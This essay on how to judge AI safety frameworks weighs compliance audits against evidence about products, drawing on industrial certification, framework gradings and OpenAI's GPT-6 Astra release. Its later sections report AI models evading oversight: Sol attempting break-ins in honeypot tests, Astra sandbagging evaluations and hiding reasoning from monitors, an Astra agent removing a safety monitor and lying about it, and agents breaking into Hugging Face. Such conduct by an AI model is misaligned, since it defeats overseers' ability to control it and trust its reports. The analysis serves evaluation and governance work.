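Process evidence used to carry more weight in safety engineering than it does now. According to *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, a paper about off-the-shelf digital devices in nuclear power plants, the traditional approach treated compliance with accepted practice as implying adequate safety. Over about twenty years the trend has been towards specific safety claims, each with its own argument and evidence. A set of slides called *Certification and Assurance Cases* lists the older reasoning as a fallacy. Its example is a company that concludes it makes good products because it holds a certificate for ISO 9001, the international standard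 for quality management.

The National Research Council's committee explains why judging a product by the process used to make it works better in manufacturing than in software. A factory makes thousands of identical parts, so inspecting a sample shows how good the process is and how good the other parts are likely to be. Software developers rarely build the same thing twice. The committee accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but finds the correlation too weak to count as evidence that a particular system is dependable. It adds that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Some certification schemes implied that developers who followed the most demanding procedures could expect less than one failure in a billion hours, and the committee concluded that such claims had no scientific basis.

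A new AI model is much more like the software than the factory part. Developers train it largely to give it abilities the previous model lacked, so a good record with the previous model is limited evidence about the new one.

Full compliance with a rule can also end in disaster, because the rule is a proxy for something else. The committee distinguishes a requirement, which concerns what should happen in the physical world, from a specification, which concerns what the software must do with the signals it gets. In September 1993 an Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy wind. Its designers wanted to block reverse thrust only in flight, so they had the software disable it unless the landing gear on both sides was compressed. The plane skimmed along the wet runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, then ran off the end and hit an embankment, killing one pilot. The software had fully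 met its specification, but the designers had wrongly assumed that uncompressed landing gear always means a plane is in the air.

For an AI developer, the framework corresponds to the specification and acceptable risk to the requirement. Assumptions connect the two, for instance that people can't do much damage with a model that scores below the threshold. A compliance auditor could find nothing wrong even if such an assumption were as false as the one about the landing gear.

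The committee proposes starting with the goal instead. Stakeholders agree on what the system must not do. The developers then make specific claims, such as that a radiation machine will never exceed a certain dose, and justify them with evidence that others can check. The developers choose their own methods, but the committee puts the burden of proof on them, treating software as "guilty until proven innocent".

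The committee declined to accept process as proof, but it did not find that process doesn't matter, so its position gives critics of compliance audits only limited support. It said it lacked the data to support or contradict any particular way of building software. It also suggested that aviation's excellent software record owes a lot to the industry's safety culture, and that much of the value of DO-178B, the main aviation software standard, may lie in the culture that its strict rules encourage. That is a reason to have such rules, and probably to audit compliance with them.

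Evidence about the product has limits as well. Testers can find errors in a program but can't prove that it has none, and a correct result on one input may be weak evidence about the next. A baby walker can tip over in a limited number of ways, whereas a user can type anything into an AI model.

Several authors recommend using both kinds of evidence. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, considers it sensible to combine compliance with standards and a separate argument for safety. He describes some people who think compliance is enough and others who build their own argument and ignore the experience that standards contain. MITRE's *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (2021) describes audits as necessary for checking that an organisation meets minimum criteria, but calls for separate evaluations of whether its safety programme reduces risk to an acceptable level.

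### Why people settle for evidence of process

Inspectors in many industries spend their time on paperwork, despite the value of evidence about the product. Rae and Provan (2019) offer an explanation in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. "Safety work" is what organisations do in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, meetings and reports. The "safety of work" is whether people avoid injury. They argue that evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence about the safety of work because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure.

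In their talk to inspectors, Provan and Rae described crews who repair water pipes by the roadside. Even people from the crew's own company have to phone the supervisor to find out where it is working, and the crew works differently once the supervisor arrives. An inspector can't watch every site all day, so she asks for documents, and she may get a great many. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with non-toxic weedkiller. Workers at another company, who expected criticism whenever they reported a problem, told him they reported only what they couldn't hide.

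Provan and Rae grant that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, but say there is very little specific evidence to show when or how. They also think organisations couldn't function without safety work, because nobody would believe the organisations were doing enough.

An AI auditor is in a similar position to the inspector, but the inspector can count injuries at the end of the year. Catastrophes are meant to be extremely rare, so a year without one gives the auditor almost no evidence of whether the framework works.

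### The best case for the inference

A defender of compliance audits could reply that the department has to judge the companies it buys from somehow, and it doesn't know them. A company that follows its own rules even when they are tedious or expensive is disciplined, and that discipline probably extends to other areas. Compliance also makes it harder to hide things. If a framework requires dated test results, written reasons and several signatures, a manager who wants to bury a frightening result needs other people to lie too and give consistent accounts. And since the department has no virologists, no access to the model's internals and no time, the auditor's opinion may be the best evidence it will get.

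Some data on OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, support the argument from discipline. Like most safety frameworks, the standard consists largely of processes and procedures. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that chose to get certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and certification then reduced the number of cases by an estimated 20%.

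A second study also found that certified workplaces were safer, but not that they improved after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. Either safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, or workplaces became safer while preparing for it.

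The disagreement matters a lot to someone deciding whether to make audits compulsory, because if safer companies are the ones that choose certification, requiring it of the rest may achieve little. The disagreement matters less to a buyer, because both studies suggest that certified workplaces are safer on average, whatever the reason.

The effect is modest, however. Suppose, by loose analogy with the American result, that models that passed an AI audit were a fifth less likely to be unsafe. If 20 in 100 models were unsafe to begin with, 16 in 100 of those that passed would be unsafe. A model that passed would then have a 0.84 chance of being safe, close to the figure for the invented weak audit. The match is partly luck, because an injury rate is not the probability that a model is unsafe, but it suggests that a real and useful statistical link can still be a weak basis for trusting a particular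 model.

Discipline may also help less with AI than it does on a building site. It helps prevent oversights, such as forgetting to put back a guard rail, which cause plenty of workplace injuries. The worst failures of an AI framework may come from things that nobody at the company knows, like an ability that the tests don't bring out. Running a poor test on schedule won't reveal that ability. But a disciplined company might be more likely to notice that the test is poor and to keep track of changes to the model after the audit, so discipline gives some support to the premises about evaluations and later changes.

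Making concealment harder mainly supports the first premise, that the audit's finding is correct. It also gives the department more reason to believe the company's test results, which matters a good deal. Despite its doubts about process, the National Research Council's committee insisted on a rigorous one because without it nobody could show that the software in use was the software the developers had tested. Likewise, an excellent evaluation of an AI model is no use to a buyer if the company ran it on a different version. But written records protect the department only against people who know about a danger and want to hide it, not against an honest mistake that everyone in the company shares.

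None of this supports the premise about acceptable risk, because a company could be disciplined and completely open and still accept more risk than the public would.

The remaining claim, that the audit is the best evidence the department can get, will sometimes be true, but the best available evidence can still be weak, and the department may be able to ask for more. METR has used unpublished data to examine Anthropic's arguments about risk, so outsiders can get evidence that bears more directly on the product than a compliance verdict does. The committee suggests that reviewing a well-made argument for a system's dependability should, as a rule of thumb, cost no more than a tenth of what the argument cost to construct. If AI developers can produce arguments of that quality, the department could hire someone to check the argument for the model it wants, and could still use the compliance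 audit to decide how far to trust the developer's records.

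## Whether the frameworks are strict enough to keep risk acceptable

Unlike a compliance auditor, who takes the framework as given, someone reviewing its adequacy asks how much risk would remain if the company followed it to the letter. The reviewer first needs a standard of acceptable risk, then works through the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, she asks whether the required tests would reveal the model's ability to cause it, whether the result would cross a threshold, and whether the safeguards would stop most of the people who tried to misuse that ability. If the framework leaves a step to the company's discretion, she should assume that the company will do the minimum.

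*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to turn such a review into grades. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), and 21 indicators that make the criteria more specific. Credibility and robustness are the two criteria most relevant to whether a framework is strict enough to keep risk acceptable. A framework is credible if evidence supports a clear causal chain from its tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk. It is robust if it would still work when a test misses something or a safeguard fails, for instance because it includes safety margins and overlapping defences. The other criteria concern whether the company would stick to its framework and whether outsiders could tell.

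Graders could apply the rubric in a survey, in a workshop where they compare reasons and revise their grades, or in an audit with access to confidential information. Alaga and his co-authors did not grade any frameworks. They weighted all seven criteria equally, though they conceded that some probably matter more.

### Twelve frameworks graded

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded twelve companies for *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, and within each group the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. Marks run from 0% for a practice the framework never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a firm promise earns more than a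 statement that the company "may" do something.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped write, got 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitments from all twelve would have scored 54%.

| Group of criteria | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best commitments combined |
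|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts, and how it would know | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment: its safeguards, and checks that they work | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance: who decides, and who can challenge them | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |

One criterion is whether a company attaches a probability to the harm it is willing to risk. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, or "the death or grave injury of thousands of people". The graders gave OpenAI a score of 10% because it described the harm but not how likely that harm would have to be for the company to consider it unacceptable. Meta and Magic also got 10%, and the other nine companies got 0%.

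This criterion makes up a third of the mark for defining a risk tolerance and, after the higher-level weights of 80%, 35% and 25% are applied, about 2.3% of the overall score. Full marks on it would have raised OpenAI's score from 33% to 35%. The checklist requires only a probability, so OpenAI could apparently have earned those marks by stating that a 50% chance of mass death was acceptable. A separate criterion covers whether companies justify taking more risk than other industries do, but it is worth less than 1% of the total.

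SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. They also read only the frameworks, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard that looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

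A low score therefore means that a reader can't tell from the framework whether following it would keep risk acceptable, not that the company's models are dangerous. The most relevant criterion is whether the company shows that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk within its stated tolerance. No company scored above 50% on this criterion, and six scored 10% or less.

### Complying while doing little

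The easiest way to see a framework's weak points is to imagine a company that wants to comply with as little effort as possible. SaferAI's study quotes all the clauses below from the framework versions it graded.

| Framework | Clause | What a reluctant company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A threshold for AI research applies to models "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates | Decide that a 50% speed-up is not substantial |
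| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | Never update them |
| xAI, August 2025 | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | Leave the system running |
| Meta | A threshold applies if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" | Wait for a rival to release a model with the same ability |
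| Anthropic, version 2.2 | If a rival lacks equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Lower them |

The first clause is weak because one of its words is undefined. The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework suggested a doubling of the rate of progress between 2020 and 2024, which an auditor could at least have tried to measure. The two clauses with "may" describe only optional steps.

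The last two clauses depend on what competitors do, and there is a reasonable argument for them. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a company that holds its own model back prevents little harm and loses customers to that rival. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage in this way. To use its clause, Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

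But these clauses judge a company by the risk its model adds rather than by the total risk. Suppose five companies sell models that can each teach a beginner to make a nerve agent. Each could correctly say that withdrawing its model would change little, and an auditor could find all five compliant, even though nobody had judged the total risk to the public acceptable. And if one company lowers its safeguards, the others may be allowed to lower theirs.

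### What OpenAI has to do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined a single framework in more detail. They borrowed a method from affordance theory, which studies how objects make actions easy, hard or impossible for people. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. They asked whether each relevant clause in OpenAI's framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. Only demands and refusals count as impossible to get around.

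They applied this scheme to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates), its Safety Advisory Group, and its board's safety committee. They also compared the risks in the framework with an MIT catalogue that sorts AI risks into 24 categories.

Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's framework requests that the company evaluate a few risks but does not require it to evaluate any. The chief executive or his delegate appoints the advisory group, controls the resources for carrying out the framework, and can reject the group's recommendations or decide without it. OpenAI had also dropped its "low" and "medium" risk levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Coggins and colleagues interpret this change as encouragement to release models with medium-level dangerous abilities without extra safeguards.

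The paper's main finding, that OpenAI's framework demands nothing, is weaker than it sounds. It rests partly on the argument that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Almost any voluntary policy would fail by that standard, however strict, so the finding can't be used to tell good frameworks from bad ones. The comparison with MIT's catalogue is also a little unfair, because many of the 21 categories that OpenAI doesn't prioritise, such as unfair discrimination, are outside what a framework for catastrophic risk is meant to cover.

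Their analysis of who can overrule whom is more useful. Suppose OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges that a model's safeguards are too weak and recommends against release, but the chief executive releases the model anyway. The board's committee can reverse the decision, but it reviews the release and lets it stand. An auditor could find that OpenAI had complied with the clauses about who decides, even though its own experts had judged the model unsafe.

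### Changing the rules

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. SaferAI tracked two that did so during its study. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils that could review decisions, including the AGI Safety Council, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

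Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but it explained the change at length. The most detailed account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version but gave his own views rather than the company's.

Many readers, and many of Anthropic's staff, took earlier versions of its safety framework as a promise that the company would stop developing or releasing more dangerous models if the required safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that implied promise. Anthropic turned its view of what would keep risk low into recommendations for the whole industry. For itself, it added regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it expects to be hard but achievable. It promised outside review of these reports only for models with extremely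 advanced abilities, but it aims to start the reviews sooner.

According to Karnofsky, the next set of safeguards would have required protecting the company's models from theft by state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. He thinks such a pause by one company would mostly help its rivals.

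He also thinks the old policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the people assessing risk to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because Anthropic might have had to stop work if it had. He doesn't believe that the company made unreasonable calls as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a stricter rule can produce worse evidence, because the people who decide whether it applies work for the company it would restrict. A review of the framework's text alone would miss this problem.

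Karnofsky's third reason is that there may be a long period when a company can no longer show that a risk is low, but nobody can yet show that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that a model posed little risk of helping people to build weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a company that paused in such a situation to look alarmist and persuade nobody.

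He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help) on the most dangerous topics, and he doesn't regard it as a failure. The improvement took co-operation from teams with other priorities. He concludes that a public goal puts the most pressure on a company when the goal is ambitious but within reach.

Critics objected to the change and to how Anthropic had described the old policy. A commenter on Karnofsky's post reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. The commenter called the new version "a meaningful breaking of a promise", even though the text had always allowed revisions. The commenter had also warned employees that no company could meet the security goal in time, and says they dismissed the warning. If that is accurate, Anthropic can't attribute the change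 entirely to unforeseeable events.

Others asked Karnofsky whether the change would start a race to the bottom, and what would stop a company from publishing a useless roadmap and a perfunctory risk report. He concedes that the policy's text does little to ensure that either document is good. He hopes that outsiders will compare the documents and shame companies that produce poor ones. That may work, but until it does, a company with such a policy could comply by publishing a poor report on time.

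SaferAI gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework 34% overall and 50% for its policy on pausing. If SaferAI cut the pausing mark to zero to reflect the loss of the old promise and changed nothing else, the total would fall by less than two percentage points. The new reports and roadmap might well raise it again. Anthropic has since reached version 3.4, so the 34% describes a policy that is no longer in force. When OpenAI's plans became public in August 2026, it was still revising the framework that both SaferAI and Coggins and colleagues had examined.

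### What happens to a compliance finding

Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release any model that can help someone make nerve agents until outside experts have spent a month trying and failing to break the model's safeguards. In January, an auditor finds that the company has complied with its framework. In February, the company replaces the testing rule with a promise to consult experts "as appropriate". In March, after two days of testing by its own staff, it releases a new model that can help someone make nerve agents. In April, a second auditor finds that the company has again complied, because the revised framework allowed the release.

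Both auditors are right, and neither has a breach to report. The January finding is still good evidence of how the company behaved under the old rule, but the buyer of the new model needs to know that the company has since loosened that rule. If the company had tightened the rule instead, the January finding would also be out of date, because nobody would yet have checked whether the company could meet the new rule.

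xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, when its framework was still a draft with specific capability thresholds. According to SaferAI's study, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, no longer contained them. A draft doesn't bind a company the way a finished policy does, so the release wasn't clearly a breach. But an auditor who used only the August version would have had no threshold to compare the model with.

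An auditor can deal with much of this by checking a release against both the current and previous versions of the framework. If the release passes only under the current version, she can report that and give the company's reasons for the change. A published log of changes, such as Anthropic's, would help. Companies could also promise not to apply loosened rules to models they have already begun to test.

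Amending a framework can be slow. Karnofsky started pushing for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy a year before it appeared, and he rejects the suggestion that the company can revise the policy whenever it likes. But Anthropic had released four more versions by July 2026, so an annual audit could easily cover several sets of rules.

### Unreasonable confidence or a first draft

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a more basic criticism, based on a review of the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All of these developers except Meta are known to have since replaced the versions reviewed, and the OpenAI version dated from 2023. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote the paper, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, but wrote in a personal capacity.

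Collman and colleagues argue that a framework typically lists the dangers a company can foresee and sets up tests for them, but nobody understands advanced AI well enough to make the list complete. Test results also show only the least a model can do. Some risk must therefore come from dangers that aren't on the list and abilities that the tests miss. None of the five companies estimated this risk or said how much of it would be acceptable. By carrying on regardless, they imply that it is small, and Collman and colleagues think they have no good grounds for that.

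Collman and colleagues give persuasion as one example. Anthropic's policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the danger well enough. The same policy required Anthropic to make a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. In their view, a poorly understood danger should be assigned more uncertainty rather than omitted.

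They also show that a few missing words can make a framework sound too certain. Where Google DeepMind wrote about measures for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they would write "we assess to pose", because the measures apply only to models that the company has correctly identified as posing those risks.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, how often tests and safeguards fail, and how much risk they will accept, even if the numbers are guesses. They expect critics to attack the numbers and consider this largely the purpose of publishing them, because people could then argue about the assumptions behind them. They add that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

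Karnofsky doesn't mention their essay, but his defence of revising the policy amounts to a reply. He always saw Anthropic's original policy as a "v1" that the company would improve through use, and he thinks the first version of most things is pretty bad. He argues that firm rules about a technology nobody understands are likely to be wrong. A company that can't change them will put effort into obeying them instead of reducing risk. He judges a framework by whether it makes things safer than they would be without it.

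Karnofsky, who led the revision of what was then the highest-scoring framework, partly agrees with Collman and colleagues. He doesn't think that either the old policy or the new one "could keep risks bound to low levels on a voluntary basis". They mainly disagree about whether there will be time to improve the framework.

People can learn from mistakes when they survive them. Carmakers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt, and many people died in crashes, but no crash could have ended civilisation. Collman and colleagues think an AI disaster could. Karnofsky did not think the catastrophic risk from the AI systems of February 2026 was high. If he is right, and the danger grows gradually enough for people to notice, there would be time for further versions of the frameworks.

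Several kinds of evidence would favour Karnofsky's view:

- companies' own tests regularly reveal dangers before users or attackers do;
- companies respond to near misses by tightening their rules, even when that delays a product;
- risk reports sometimes reach conclusions that cost the company money;
- companies meet their safety goals on time instead of watering them down.

Collman and colleagues' view would gain support if serious dangers kept appearing outside the listed categories, if models passed thresholds between rounds of testing, or if companies tended to loosen rules just before they would apply.

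The evidence so far is mixed. Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak defences supports his side, but he helped to run that work, and the critical commenter guessed that about ten hours of effort would still break basically any model. Version 3.0 fits both views. Anthropic dropped its implied promise when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, as a sceptic would have predicted, but it also gave detailed reasons based on experience. OpenAI learned from a failure when it decided to revise its framework, but only after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. A few more years without a catastrophe would not settle the matter, because Collman and colleagues accept that this could happen even if they are right.

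## What a judgement that a model is ready for release has to establish

However strict its framework is, a developer still has to decide whether to release a particular model. Suppose the government department sets aside the auditor's opinion and asks the developer why it thinks this model is safe to release. A complete answer would cover what the model can do, how it tends to behave, whether its safeguards will hold against its likely users, how much risk remains, what standard that risk has to meet, and what the developer will watch for after release.

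OpenAI's published account of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, touches on all of these. Evidence of ability comes from tests led by experts. OpenAI reported that in these tests Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. To assess behaviour, OpenAI used "honeypot" tests, which give a model a chance to break into nearby security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never tried to do so, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards.

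Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). They would still have to get past the classifiers and avoid losing their account.

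OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its launch posts give no number for the remaining risk or for the standard that risk must meet, so this phrase has to serve as both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes automatic monitoring after release, whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

Tests provide direct evidence about a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Someone has to estimate the remaining risk from those tests, and choosing the standard it must meet is a value judgement. Monitoring is a commitment to watch the model after release.

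### A safety case for one risk

A safety case puts all this into one argument that others can check. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone has to define unacceptable risk before the argument can start. In some sketches of its own, Anthropic doubts that anyone can prove mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, but thinks a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expects a full safety case to run to hundreds of pages.

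Every safety case has a claim, an argument for it, evidence for each step and assumptions. Suppose a company wants to sell the public access to a model that can provide detailed information about viruses. The company might claim that, over the next year, the release will add less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people.

The argument could go like this, with invented numbers. About 50 people a year would seriously attempt such an attack. Without the model, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and with its unrestricted help each has a 1 in 500 chance. The safeguards stop 95% of them from getting that help. The added risk is the number of people, times the share who get past the safeguards, times the increase in each one's chance of success:

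50 × 0.05 × (0.002 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0048, or about 1 in 210.

The claim fails. If the other numbers stayed the same, the safeguards would have to stop about 99% of these people to bring the added risk just under 1 in 1,000.

The company might try to reach that target by combining two layers, such as training the model to refuse and screening its answers with a classifier. If each layer stops 90% of attempts, both together stop 99%, but only if they fail independently. A user who disguises a question about anthrax as one about cattle feed might fool both at once. The calculation also assumes that people who get past the safeguards are no better at biology than those who don't. If people who are good at evading safeguards also tend to be good at biology, the risk is higher.

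An audit of process would help with some steps of this argument much more than others.

| Step | Evidence needed | What an audit of process could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 people a year would seriously try. | Crime and intelligence data, and experts' estimates | The company consulted the experts it said it would. |
| The model raises a beginner's chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. | A trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model | Staff ran the trial on the right version and reported all the results. |
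| The safeguards stop 99% of them. | Long attacks by skilled people on the finished system | The attacks took place, and engineers made the promised repairs. |
| Nobody steals the model. | Break-in attempts by hired security testers | Staff use the required access controls. |
| The company blocks a new trick within days. | Drills, and records of earlier responses | Enough staff are on duty, and the logs show how fast they respond. |
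| A 1 in 1,000 chance is acceptable. | No test can settle this | The right people approved the figure. |

An audit is most useful for theft and response times, because both depend heavily on whether staff do what they are supposed to. The two numbers that affect the result most are the increase in a beginner's chance of success and the share of attackers the safeguards stop. An audit can't supply either, because they come from evidence about the model.

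The trial of beginners also can't measure the danger directly, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon. The company has to infer the danger from harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work. Volunteers might fail because these tasks are harder than the real thing, or succeed because the tasks leave out the hardest part.

### One model, several releases

In the example, 99% effective safeguards keep the added risk from public access just under 1 in 1,000. If the company instead limits access to trusted testers, and its screening lets in only one would-be attacker in a thousand, the added risk falls to about 1 in 10,500, even if the testers have no other safeguards. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it on their own computers and remove its refusals. All 50 would-be attackers could get unrestricted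 help, which would raise the added risk to nearly 1 in 10.

The company also can't take back published weights. If a model is available only through an API (a connection that lets customers use the model on the company's computers) and somebody discovers a year later that it is more dangerous than the tests suggested, the company can try to block the dangerous requests. It can't do that with published weights, so the evidence that they are safe to publish has to remain valid long after release.

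Internal use nearly removes the risk from malicious strangers but increases the risk from the model itself misbehaving. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article in the Japanese online newspaper 日本時事新聞 about OpenAI's November account of its safety stages, reports that a model in internal deployment can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. A model that misbehaves with that access could do damage that no customer of a chatbot could.

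OpenAI therefore relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Before employees can use a model for ordinary work, staff test its alignment and how easily monitors can follow its actions. For public release, OpenAI adds more safety tests, outside testing of its most capable models, and investigations that look for misuse across several accounts. Passing the tests for one stage is some evidence that a model is ready for the next, but a model that behaves well when employees use it hasn't yet been used by people who are trying to make it cause harm.

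Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. OpenAI applies the risk assessment in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the danger is that a model might evade human oversight.

### Why the evidence is uncertain

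A capability test shows what a model did with particular tools, instructions and time, and someone with better tools may get more out of it. OpenAI sometimes uses far larger setups in research than it offers the public. 日本時事新聞 mentions 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A short test of one agent might reveal little about what 10,000 could do together.

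Outside testers often lack time to draw out a model's best performance. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to assess Astra in five business days and reduced the scope of its work. It got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under a standard adopted by several evaluation groups, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. A low score after four days is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though a high score would be quite alarming.

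Tests also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. A perfect score can support a finding that a model is dangerous, but it can't show how dangerous. Once every new model gets full marks, the test no longer helps to show that a model falls below a threshold.

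A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or hide what it can do. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. OpenAI's results give some support to this worry. OpenAI found that when staff pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there.

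OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests in which staff told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. This is fair, since a model that can deceive may not tend to do so. But the reassuring results come from alignment tests, and a model that could recognize those tests and hide its intentions would also do well on them. Evidence from outside these tests would help, such as from methods that examine the model's internals without relying on what it writes. OpenAI also calls for such methods.

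Finally, an accurate test result may not carry over to real use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper, published on 13 November 2026, in which Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a blunt request but comply after a user has changed the context over twenty messages. With agents, the problem may be the order of the steps. OpenAI paused internal deployment of one model after incidents in which each action could look acceptable but the whole sequence led to an outcome no one would have approved. It then used the incidents to create new evaluations.

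Astra may be an example of the same gap. In pre-release tests that began just after an automatic reviewer had blocked one of its actions, Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. But according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. The incident shows that a clean test result doesn't rule out misbehaviour in use. It doesn't show that the tests were useless, because a model that misbehaves rarely can still be an improvement.

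A finding about one specific danger can be fairly solid even when nobody can show that the model as a whole is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. But he also thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal.

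### Finding no danger and ruling it out

A developer whose tests found no danger can rule danger out only if the tests were good enough that they would probably have found it if it were there.

A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 honeypot tests without misbehaving (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 clean tests therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. In general, *n* clean tests rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*. Over a million similar customer tasks, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 attempts to break into something. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the company would need about three million clean tests, and that assumes the tests resemble real use and the model can't recognise them.

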